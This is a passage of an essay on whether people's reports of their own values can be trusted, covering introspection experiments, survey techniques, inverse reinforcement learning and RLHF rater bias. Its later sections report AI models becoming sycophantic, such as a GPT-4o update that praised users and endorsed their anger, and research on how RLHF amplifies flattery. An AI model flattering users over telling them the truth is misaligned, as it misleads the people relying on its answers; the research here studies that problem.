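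After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between these ratings and the fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in the second. The third study used real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The average correlation in that study was 0.57.

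About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films was 0.52. Participants described their method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson would have asked whether an outsider could be just as accurate. So Morris and colleagues recruited new participants as observers and paired each with someone from an earlier study. The observer saw all of that person's choices, then estimated the weights and the method behind them. Unlike the people who had made the choices, observers earned a bonus for accuracy. This was a harder test for self-knowledge than the job-applicant experiment, where the outsiders had only a brief description.

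The people who had made the choices still did better. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes, compared with about 0.63 for observers, and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.32. The choosers were also more likely to identify their own method correctly. So they had some information about their choices that observers could not get from the choices alone.

That source may not have been introspection. A woman who has always hated small flats could use that fact to work out how she had just chosen, and an observer wouldn't know it. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar in age and background to the person they were judging did no better than others. The distinction hardly matters for value specification, because either way it would be better to ask the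 woman than to rely on an outsider who had watched her choose.

The results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

Individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, however, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it. People who described themselves as insightful had no clear advantage, so a developer who wanted to give more weight to people with good self-knowledge couldn't find them by asking how insightful they are.

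### How both sets of results can be right

The stocking shoppers and the renters were answering different questions. The shoppers failed to notice an influence unrelated to the stockings' quality, while the renters reported how much they cared about attributes listed in front of them. Morris and colleagues also shuffled which home appeared on which side of the table, so a habit of preferring the home on the right would have looked like random noise. A renter could have had that habit without knowing it and still scored 0.86.

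Nisbett and Wilson would have expected her to do well, since they thought people explain themselves accurately when the real influences are easy to notice and are plausible causes. But they would not have expected her to beat an observer who had seen every choice. The new evidence counts against them on this second point, and suggests that people have some real knowledge of how they weigh things up, at least when they consider those things consciously.

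The conditions also favoured accurate self-knowledge. Participants were given a table of attributes, which few real decisions come with, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. (The section on reflection discusses whether thinking about one's reasons makes choices worse.) The stakes were low, and preferences such as wanting a large kitchen were nothing to be ashamed of.

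Morris and colleagues have not tested choices where an honest answer would be embarrassing. They warn that in choices involving other people, participants may not want to know about their own biases or admit them. The misremembered gifts in the previous section give some reason to expect lower accuracy in such choices.

The same method could test this directly. Suppose the donor from the first section made 100 choices between charities that differed in how many people they helped, where they worked and how many of her friends would see her name on a list of supporters. The model would estimate how much each attribute mattered to her, and she would then give her own estimates, with a bonus for accuracy. If an observer's estimates were less accurate than hers for most attributes but more accurate for how much being seen by friends mattered, that would be good evidence of a hidden motive.

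### Unstable reasons and slanted reasons

A person who is only confabulating has no motive to prefer one reason over another, so the reason she gives depends on what is in front of her. If she is handed the other photograph, she praises dark hair instead of fair. Someone who deceives herself about her motives needs a particular conclusion, and should reach it whatever is in front of her. If the donor merely confabulates, she might say on Monday that she gives because of a news report and on Friday that she gives because of a friend. If she is deceiving herself, both explanations will probably make her look kind.

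Made-up reasons don't vary entirely at random, so averaging over many people wouldn't remove all the error. Nisbett and Wilson stress that people's mistakes about themselves are systematic, because people share the same theories about why they act. The stocking shoppers, for example, shared the mistake of overlooking the effect of position. When a culture's standard explanation is flattering, people can give flattering reasons without wanting to flatter themselves.

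For example, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Their participants denied that this had influenced them, however the researchers asked. The denial could be self-serving, since it is unpleasant to think that one ignored a person in trouble because there was a crowd, but a mistaken theory about helping is enough to explain it. People who had only heard the experiments described, and so had no misconduct to excuse, also thought a crowd would not affect whether they or anyone else helped.

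Most people think that charity is for helping others, so the donor might likewise say she gives to help the poor only because that explanation is the obvious one. A flattering reason is not enough to show that she is deceiving herself. A researcher could test for self-deception by asking her what motivates other donors in the same circumstances. If she says that an audience would influence them but denies that it influences her, the common belief about charity can't explain the difference, although she might really be an exception.

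Developers could deal with some of the instability by asking people the same question on different days, with different examples and wording, and giving less weight to reasons that keep changing. Asking again won't correct a consistent bias, though. A donor who says every time that she only wants to help the poor may know herself well, be repeating what everyone says about charity, or be deceiving herself.

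## Asking people about their values, and inferring values from behaviour

Survey researchers have many ways to get franker answers to embarrassing questions, and developers who ask people about their values could borrow them. How much these methods help depends on whether the person knows the truth. *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* describes a way to check this. If a woman understates her weight, a researcher can find out when she last weighed herself. If it was this morning, she is probably lying, but if it was years ago, she may have made a flattering guess. A researcher who doubts the donor's stated reasons for giving can't run this check, because no instrument measures those reasons.

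### Making honesty safe

Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, reviewed 121 experiments on ways to reduce self-flattering answers. Although anonymity removes one reason to lie, extra anonymity did not reduce such answers in any of the four experiments that tested it, perhaps because people taking online surveys already assume that nobody will identify them. Changing how people took the survey, usually by replacing an interviewer with an online form, produced franker answers in 8 of 16 experiments.

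People still exaggerate when there is no interviewer to impress. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?*, Brenner and DeLamater studied students' reports of their exercise and attributed the exaggeration to identity. On this account, a student who says how often she works out is partly saying that she is the kind of person who works out, so anonymity won't correct her answer. Her answer may misstate how much she exercised but still indicate fairly well how she wants to live, which a developer might find more useful.

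Researchers can pay people for accuracy only when there is a fact to check the answer against, so the best tests concern beliefs rather than values. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of a game, with a prize of $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Among fans whose own team was playing, 81.0% picked it when the prize was $5 and 75.7% when it was $50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some had good reason to pick their team, but fans of the weaker team were also far more likely than neutral fans to expect it to win. The optimism persisted among the 313 people whose other answers strongly suggested that they believed their predictions.

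*Do people really believe they are above average?* (Williams and Gilovich, 2008) reports an experiment closer to self-knowledge, in which people bet on their flattering ratings of their own traits. According to Simmons and Massey, people were as willing to bet on these ratings as on a lottery with the same odds. If they had been bluffing, they should have preferred the lottery, so the result suggests that they believed their ratings, although some may have bet on themselves because they enjoyed it.

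### A worked list experiment

A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. Suppose a researcher divides 2,000 donors at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I gave to more than one charity last year", and each donor reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four and a fifth: "I give partly so that other people will think well of me." If the first group's average is 1.60 and the second group's is 1.95, the fifth statement added 0.35, so about 35% of donors counted it as true.

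If only 15% say yes when the researcher asks directly, the list has exposed the 20% who knew about the motive and hid it. The table shows an invented population that would produce these results.

| The donor | Share of donors | Answer to the direct question | Counts the fifth statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants esteem and admits it | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Wants esteem, knows it and hides it | 20% | No | Yes |
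| Wants esteem and doesn't know it | 25% | No | No |
| Doesn't want esteem | 40% | No | No |

The true figure is 60%, but the researcher sees only the 15% and the 35%. Donors in the third row count the statements honestly but leave out the fifth because they think it is false. The results would be the same if nobody were in the third row and 65% of donors didn't want esteem, so the list experiment can't show whether any error remains.

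List experiments have trouble with ordinary lies too. If the donors' counts had a standard deviation of about 1, the estimate of 35% could be off by about nine percentage points either way, even with 2,000 people. List experiments reduced flattering answers in 15 of the 29 cases Zaal and colleagues reviewed. *Addressing sensitivity bias in survey questions on sexual behaviour* mentions a South African survey in which a list experiment on HIV came no closer to the known infection rate than a direct question did.

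Randomised response protects people with chance instead. In one version, each person secretly draws a card from a deck. A 1 or 2 means she must say yes, a 3 or 4 means she must say no, and any other card means she should answer honestly. In a 40-card Spanish deck, a fifth of the cards force a yes, a fifth force a no, and three-fifths call for the truth, so:

share saying yes = 0.2 + 0.6 × share for whom the honest answer is yes

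If 41% of donors said yes, the researcher would again estimate 35%. A donor who doesn't know about her wish for esteem draws a six and honestly says no. Some people also refuse to give a forced yes because it feels like confessing to something they haven't done.

Forgiving wording has the best record. It worked in all 18 experiments in the review, although they came from only four papers, and 12 came from just one. The researchers opened with a remark that made the awkward answer seem normal, or offered softer options such as "only when necessary". Forgiving wording is also the remedy most likely to help with self-deception, since a person may look more honestly at a motive that seems less shameful. A survey could tell the donor that many generous people give more when friends are watching, and ask how often she does. But she may agree because the question suggests it. Researchers would miss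 that mistake if they assumed, as they often do, that more admissions mean more truthful answers.

Only one of five experiments on kind or helpful behaviour changed people's answers. We would expect this if people were sincerely mistaken about how kind they were, but also if their answers were true. Five experiments are also too few to rely on.

People can deliberately raise their scores on questionnaires that measure how much they flatter themselves. In *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession*, students scored higher on the self-deception scale when told to answer as if they were applying for a job than when told to answer honestly. Since the scale doesn't measure only sincere error, developers couldn't confidently use it to correct what people say.

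### Asking friends and asking the public

Friends can sometimes correct a person's flattering answer about herself. They see what she does and have less reason to protect her pride, and other people's predictions of how she will do are sometimes more accurate than her own. The donor's friends may have noticed that she gives more at dinners than at home.

Friends are less reliable when they explain why the donor acts as she does. Zaal and colleagues warn that people who answer for somebody else can't observe her feelings and attitudes, may attribute their own beliefs to her, and tend to flatter people they know. Answering for others reduced flattering answers in 6 of 13 experiments, but some of these asked about a stranger such as "a typical German consumer", which mainly reveals what respondents think of people in general. Friends may also repeat the explanation they have heard from the donor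 for years. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, people knew better than observers how they had chosen flats and films. It would be sensible to ask friends what the donor does, especially where the honest answer is unflattering, and to ask the donor what she cares about.

Some developers have asked the public what AI systems should value. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the results. The Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what they would pay attention to in difficult cases, such as advising a girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. Neither project compared what participants said with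 how they behaved.

That omission matters less than it would in a survey about motives. Someone who proposes that an AI should tell donors which charities work makes no claim about why she gives. But self-interest can affect which rule people propose, as it did for the people in Konow's experiment who came to favour the pay rule that had benefited them. Including people who would gain from different rules should cancel some of this bias, although it won't help with rules that nearly everybody likes to be seen supporting.

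In a discussion, other participants can point out that a proposal suits the person who made it, but they are also an audience to persuade. In the Munich experiment, the prospect of persuading someone made people privately more overconfident. A private interview avoids this audience and lets the interviewer follow up on vague answers and ask about trade-offs. As one reader of the LessWrong post *Using lying to detect human values* remarked, "I value animals" is less informative than "I value animals more than economic growth".

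### A lie detector for values

As a more ambitious remedy, Armstrong (2018) suggested training an AI system to recognise lies about factual matters, then giving it a large collection of people's statements about their values. The system would treat the statements that looked honest as evidence of what people value. Armstrong argued that people have a mental model of their own values, so claims about those values feel to them like factual claims. Lying about either should then produce the same hesitations and grimaces.

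If Trivers is right that people who believe what they say give fewer signs of deceit, the method will accept the self-deceived reports that most need correcting. In the invented population above, 850 of the 1,000 donors deny wanting esteem: 200 are lying, 250 are sincerely wrong and 400 are right. If the detector catches 80% of the liars and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it accepts 625 denials, of which 40 are lies, 225 are sincere mistakes and 360 are true.

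The detector helps somewhat, reducing the share of accepted denials that are false from 53% to 42%. But the share that are sincere mistakes rises from 29% to 36%, and the detector has now classified these as honest. A developer who trusted that classification would find the mistakes harder to notice.

Another reader of the post made a similar objection. This reader had seen people claim values they plainly lacked, and said that most of them truly believed they were kind or loved animals, and overlooked their own behaviour even when it was obvious to others. The objection doesn't depend on Trivers's evolutionary explanation, since any detector that looks for signs of lying will miss people who believe what they say.

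Armstrong's method might still catch partial self-deception, if people who partly know the truth show some of the signs of lying. Researchers could also train a detector on sincere but inflated claims. They could record people making such claims about their test scores, which are easy to check, and see whether anything in their speech or bodies distinguishes them from people whose claims are accurate. Nobody knows whether such signs exist, or whether they would carry over to claims about values.

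Routine lie detection could also make the problem worse. It would punish donors who know they want esteem and spare those who want it without knowing, which gives everyone a reason to avoid examining their own motives. Trivers's theory predicts more self-deception under this condition.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Watching what people do avoids relying on their descriptions of themselves. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts with a record of someone's actions and looks for a reward function, which scores outcomes much as a utility function does, under which those actions would make sense. To do this, it needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The usual one is that people choose better options more often but make random slips:

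probability of an action ∝ e^(α × value of the action)

Here α measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. When α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α rises, she makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the donor can give to the same charity at a public dinner or anonymously online, and chooses the dinner 73% of the time. With α set to 1, the system would infer that giving at the dinner is worth one unit more to her than giving anonymously.

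Inferring a person's values from their behaviour goes wrong if their mistakes aren't random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows two weeks to write a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. Taken at face value, this behaviour suggests that the student likes to lose sleep and be late. Other cases are ambiguous even to people. Owain Evans, an AI researcher interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party instead. Perhaps she gave in to temptation, or perhaps she values living for the moment.

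### One record, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which stands for everything that turns her goals into actions, including her biases:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

They then suppose that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help. Even then, any reward function (a set of goals) fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that ignores the goals and produces exactly the behaviour that the system observed.

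Suppose the donor gives $100 when others are watching and $20 when she is alone. This fits both readings of her bank records from the first section. She may want to help the poor but be biased by attention, because people talking about the cause keep it in her mind, or she may want esteem and be wrong about her own motives. But she may also want nothing and act from habit, or even want to harm the poor and be very bad at it.

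When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each pair of planner and goals. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The account on which the donor wants nothing contains that information and almost nothing else, so it is about as short as possible. A realistic account must also specify how strongly an audience affects her and when. Choosing the simplest account therefore tends to favour the absurd one over the realistic one.

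It also can't tell a goal from its opposite. If the system puts a minus sign in front of the donor's goals and another in front of her planner, the two cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The new program is only slightly longer than the original, but it describes someone who wants the opposite.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account must be longer, and they support this by pointing out how much detail human biases involve. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include that.

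People dismiss the idea that the donor is trying to harm the poor because they share assumptions about what human beings want and how badly they plan. A machine would need those assumptions too, so the theorem matters even if people never seem to have the problem it describes. The two plausible readings of the donor are harder to choose between, because people who share all the usual assumptions still disagree about them.

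Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that the same behaviour can fit opposite goals. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but her opponent Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards will probably beat his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a human brain, they would first have to know what each part of the "code" meant. Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal to find people's values through neuroscience faces the same difficulty.

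Experiments can narrow the possibilities. Researchers could show the donor a touching film about the charity's work while she is alone. If her gift rose to $100, this would support the idea that attention explains the effect of an audience. A cynic could answer that the film made her want to admire herself. To reject that answer, the researchers would have to assume something about how films affect people, though the assumption may be quite reasonable.

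### Modelling people's mistakes

Some researchers build particular mistakes into the model they use to infer values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for impatience, which it represents by dividing the value of a future reward by 1 + k × delay. With k at 1 per day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), yet $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who discounts future rewards this way makes sensible plans but abandons them when temptation is close.

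In one of their examples, a simulated person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, since she may have given in to temptation when her route took her near a doughnut shop. In a related test, 120 people who had seen earlier evidence that someone liked the café also rated temptation as the best explanation for a detour to the doughnut shop. A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, but it would stop a system from acting as if she prefers doughnuts.

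A person's biases can even make her goals easier to infer, if the observer knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so her route doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her bias can infer her preference from her route.

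This approach works better for the drinker who regrets every glass than for the donor. The false beliefs in Evans and colleagues' model are about the world, such as whether a noodle shop is open. If the donor wants esteem but believes she doesn't, such a model has her act just as she would if she knew. Her mistake appears only in what she says, so a system that ignores her words can't detect self-deception about motives. The system needs both her words and her actions, and a rule for what to do when they disagree.

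The precautions a donor takes might help show which of her motives she regards as weaknesses. Evans and colleagues describe someone who takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop, which suggests that she regards her taste for doughnuts as a weakness. Similarly, if the donor set up a monthly anonymous payment so that her giving no longer depended on who was watching, that would suggest she doesn't want the audience to matter.

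### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list of biases in advance. They simulated 12 kinds of people, some of them impatient, short-sighted or overconfident, searching a grid for rewards, and trained a neural network to learn how each kind planned. They then measured how much of the possible reward a system would collect for these people if it acted on the goals it had inferred.

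The system collected 86.4% of the possible reward on average when the network started by assuming that people are close to rational and then adjusted to the data. Without that starting assumption, it collected 2.6%. Assuming perfect rationality throughout gave 67.0%, and allowing for random mistakes gave 79.7%. The data therefore improved results when the network started with a rough assumption about people, but were nearly useless otherwise. The simulated people were also far simpler than real ones and had no image to protect.

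If the donor wants to help the poor, it is a mistake to give five times as much when others are present and to ignore the report on her charity, but both make good sense if she wants esteem. A system that assumes people are nearly rational will therefore lean towards the cynical conclusion that she wants esteem, while one that relies on what she says will lean towards the flattering conclusion that she wants to help the poor.

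Shah and colleagues also tested a version in which the system knew people's true goals on some tasks, learned their biases from those tasks and used what it learned to infer their goals on the rest. This did slightly better, at 89.5%. With real people, developers could learn about biases from choices such as renting a flat, where people seem to report their preferences well. But Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. A bias that protects someone's image may not show up when she is choosing a flat. To learn that bias from charitable giving, the system would need to know some donors' real motives in advance.

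### Choosing the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann don't treat their theorem as a reason to give up, and they recommend adding a few "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. One example is Armstrong's idea that lies about values resemble lies about facts. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that even the usual starting point, that a person's values form a single utility function, is a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice.

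This supports premise 4, that using any other source to correct people's reports of their values requires assumptions. But the premise is less damaging than it sounds, because people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day using assumptions they can't prove, and they often agree. The practical question is whether developers can find assumptions that most people would accept after seeing what they imply.

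A system that infers people's values could openly state its assumption about which evidence to trust. It could trust what people say they want, unless they take it back after seeing a record of their own behaviour. For a donor who gave $100 in front of others and $20 alone, the system would show her both gifts and ask whether she wants her giving to depend on who is in the room. Alternatively, it could trust whatever people consistently pay for, in which case it would book her a table at the next charity dinner.

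## Training AI on human judgements

To infer the donor's goals from her gifts, a system has to assume something about how her wants lead to her choices. RLHF needs a similar assumption about raters, the people who compare AI answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, called its reward, and the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

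probability of choosing A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. With two options, the formula is the same one used in inverse reinforcement learning for the donor's choice between a public dinner and an anonymous gift.

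Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the reward model learns them from raters' choices. For each comparison, training penalises the model by −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is small if the model scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large if it scored them the wrong way round. After many comparisons, the model's scores predict what raters choose, so they reflect whatever influenced those choices, including things the raters would be embarrassed to admit.

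### Why a slant is worse than noise

Suppose a man asks an AI system about his business plan. Answer A praises the plan but misses a serious flaw, which answer B points out. A is worse than B by 0.5, but the praise adds 1.0 to its appeal, so raters choose as if A were better by 0.5. About 62% of them choose A, since σ(0.5) = 0.62. A developer with 100 comparisons might suspect that A is better, and one with a million would be sure.

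Now suppose that praise has no effect, but 20% of the labels flip at random because raters misclick or lose concentration. The flips raise the share of labels favouring A from 38% to 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 62%, or about 43%. The reward model then estimates B's lead at 0.3 instead of 0.5, but it still ranks B first, and more data makes that ranking more certain.

The first calculation assumes that praise sways every rater. The experiments on motives and morals suggested that perhaps 5% to 20% of people deceive themselves in any one situation where the truth is unflattering. If praise sways only one rater in five, A again gets 43% of the votes, so B still wins. A swayed minority matters more when the answers are closer in quality. If A is worse by only 0.2, it overtakes B once praise sways about 21% of raters.

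The next stage of training can turn a small slant into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers. In the simplest case, where all flattering answers to a question earn one reward and all honest answers earn another, their result becomes:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

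The reward gap is the reward for flattery minus the reward for honesty, and β measures how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. Suppose the model originally flatters in 20% of its answers and β is 4. With the slanted raters, the gap is 0.5 and flattery rises from 20% to 65%. With the random flips, the gap is −0.3 and flattery still falls, but only to 7%, compared with 3% with perfect labels.

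Flattering answers can win most comparisons and still lose overall, because the reward model also reflects the margin of each vote. If the flattering answer gets 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten and 5% in the tenth, the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove this for raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and give a counterexample for others.

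### Swapping raters' choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters for choice blindness by hiring 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After half of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked, and they had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

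Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that raters' preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. But the swaps happened after raters had chosen, whereas in ordinary labelling the platform records the rater's click and nobody swaps anything. The experiment shows that people poorly remember which of two unfamiliar texts they just chose, or are reluctant to object, and that they readily justify whatever is in front of them. It doesn't show that 91%, or even 10%, of ordinary labels are wrong.

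The participants' memory was also better than the 91% suggests. AI raters, whose work Wu checked, found that 34.5% of the explanations described the answer the participant had chosen, while 21% described the substitute. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either. The experiment is evidence of confabulation rather than self-deception, because participants had nothing to gain by defending the wrong text about Lucifer.

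The experiment suggests that written explanations are a poor check on labels, and that raters may not catch a software fault. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings. Nobody found the bug for months, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Asking the same person twice is a better test of the original labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for very similar items that the same rater had scored on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater scored the same exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, so that person probably had no preference about it.

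Less consistent raters judged requests to an AI to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Simply averaging the ratings could therefore mislead a developer, but this difference between raters doesn't have to come from self-deception. Someone who scores almost every request near 100 for harm has little room to contradict herself, which may explain part of the difference.

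### How many bad labels a reward model can absorb

In another experiment, Wu randomly flipped labels in a collection of 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained two reward models on the altered data. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 32.6%. Yet accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only slightly. The smaller model lost 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped.

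Wu considers this hidden damage because a developer who checks only accuracy would miss it. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts smaller gaps. When two answers have close scores, flipping a share f of the labels multiplies the gap between them by about 1 − 2f. Flipping 25% would therefore cut the gap to about half, even if the trained model still ranked every pair correctly. One of Wu's two figures is above half and the other is below.

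Some of the damage was real, however. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers and used a model trained on the unflipped labels to judge the picks. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The damaged reward models still gave their picks higher scores the more answers they had to choose from. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left most of it intact. If flattery mostly changes close judgements, as in the calculation above, it may do more harm than its overall frequency suggests.

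Wu chose these percentages as test values, so they don't estimate how many real labels are wrong. Both reward models were also much smaller than the ones companies use, and larger ones may tolerate more errors.

### Do raters reward flattery?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers thought it felt slightly wrong. OpenAI went with the users' judgement and released the update, but began withdrawing it four days later.

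Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much the clicks contributed. Shapira and colleagues measured the problem more directly by giving public reward models questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the average scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on 30% to 40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

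A reward model may favour a false answer because it lacks the correct information, so researchers also need to examine the human choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices in three collections. In HH-RLHF, the collection Wu used, paid workers compare answers while playing the part of the user. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own messages. Community Alignment contains choices from people in five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

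An AI grader judged how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more supportive answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less supportive one.

| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
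| A correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| A moral or personal claim that is open to dispute | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| A moral or personal claim that is wrong | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| An unsupported claim about oneself | Too few cases | Too few cases | −7.7 |

Overall, raters only slightly preferred supportive answers, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. In Community Alignment, they even tended to reject answers that agreed with users' unsupported claims about themselves. This counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery.

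The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred answers that supported mistaken moral claims. Voters there judge replies to their own messages, and some may be asking whether they treated a friend badly. Those who are have something to excuse, like the people who misremembered their selfish gifts. Workers who only play the part of a user have less at stake, and their preference for such answers is much weaker. This pattern fits self-deception, but the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models. An AI grader also decided which moral claims were mistaken, so some voters may have had a reasonable case.

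Raters can't be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version changed its answers more often after such objections, including versions trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons between answers.

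### What raters enjoy and what they think good

A thumbs-up may mean that the answer pleased the user, that the user thought it was good advice, or both. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people prefer and trust AI models that validate them, even though such models can worsen their judgement. If someone asked the man with the business plan whether AI systems should flatter people, he would probably say no, and that sincere opinion would conflict with his click.

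A person who chooses an AI's answer because it praises his plan is deceiving himself about his motive if he sincerely thinks he chose it for its accuracy and his vanity keeps him from noticing the real reason. But he may know that it is only praise, enjoy it and choose the answer anyway, much as a drinker enjoys a glass he will regret. Or he may believe the praise, in which case he is wrong about his plan but may still be right about why he chose the answer.

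The donor could make the same mistake when she rates an AI's answers. Suppose she asks whether she should check that her charity's programmes work, and the AI gives her two answers. In one, it assures her that her generosity is what counts, and in the other, it tells her to read the report. She picks the first and says it is more considerate. A rater with no charity of her own would have less reason to pick it, though many people like to think that good intentions are enough.

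Raters may also favour answers that support their side of an argument. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some apparent flattery is self-agreement, in which a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief picks the answer that repeats it. This can be an honest error, but it becomes self-deception if wanting to be right makes her overlook a flaw she would have noticed in an argument for the other side.

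Raters may also favor answers that sound virtuous. A rater can pick the answer that recommends a large sacrifice, and think of herself as someone who would make it, without having to make it. A model trained on such choices might urge people to give away far more than its raters would. The evidence for this is thin, because studies of sycophancy measure agreement with the user, and an answer can sound virtuous without agreeing with the user.

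Researchers could test all three possibilities with the method Morris and colleagues used for flats and films. Raters would compare many answers about their own conduct and many about a stranger's. If they gave agreement more weight when the answers were about their own conduct, and sincerely denied doing so, self-deception would be a good explanation.

### Written principles and AI graders

People's choices between answers still shape AI models in 2026, but the companies don't publish how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, and that paid workers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers, among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's public summary for its Gemma 4 models both list human preference data among the materials for later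 training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it combined rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with its Model Spec.

Written principles have replaced some of the human ratings used to train AI. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses its constitution to criticise and revise its own answers during training. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank answers, and that these rankings can replace human comparisons.

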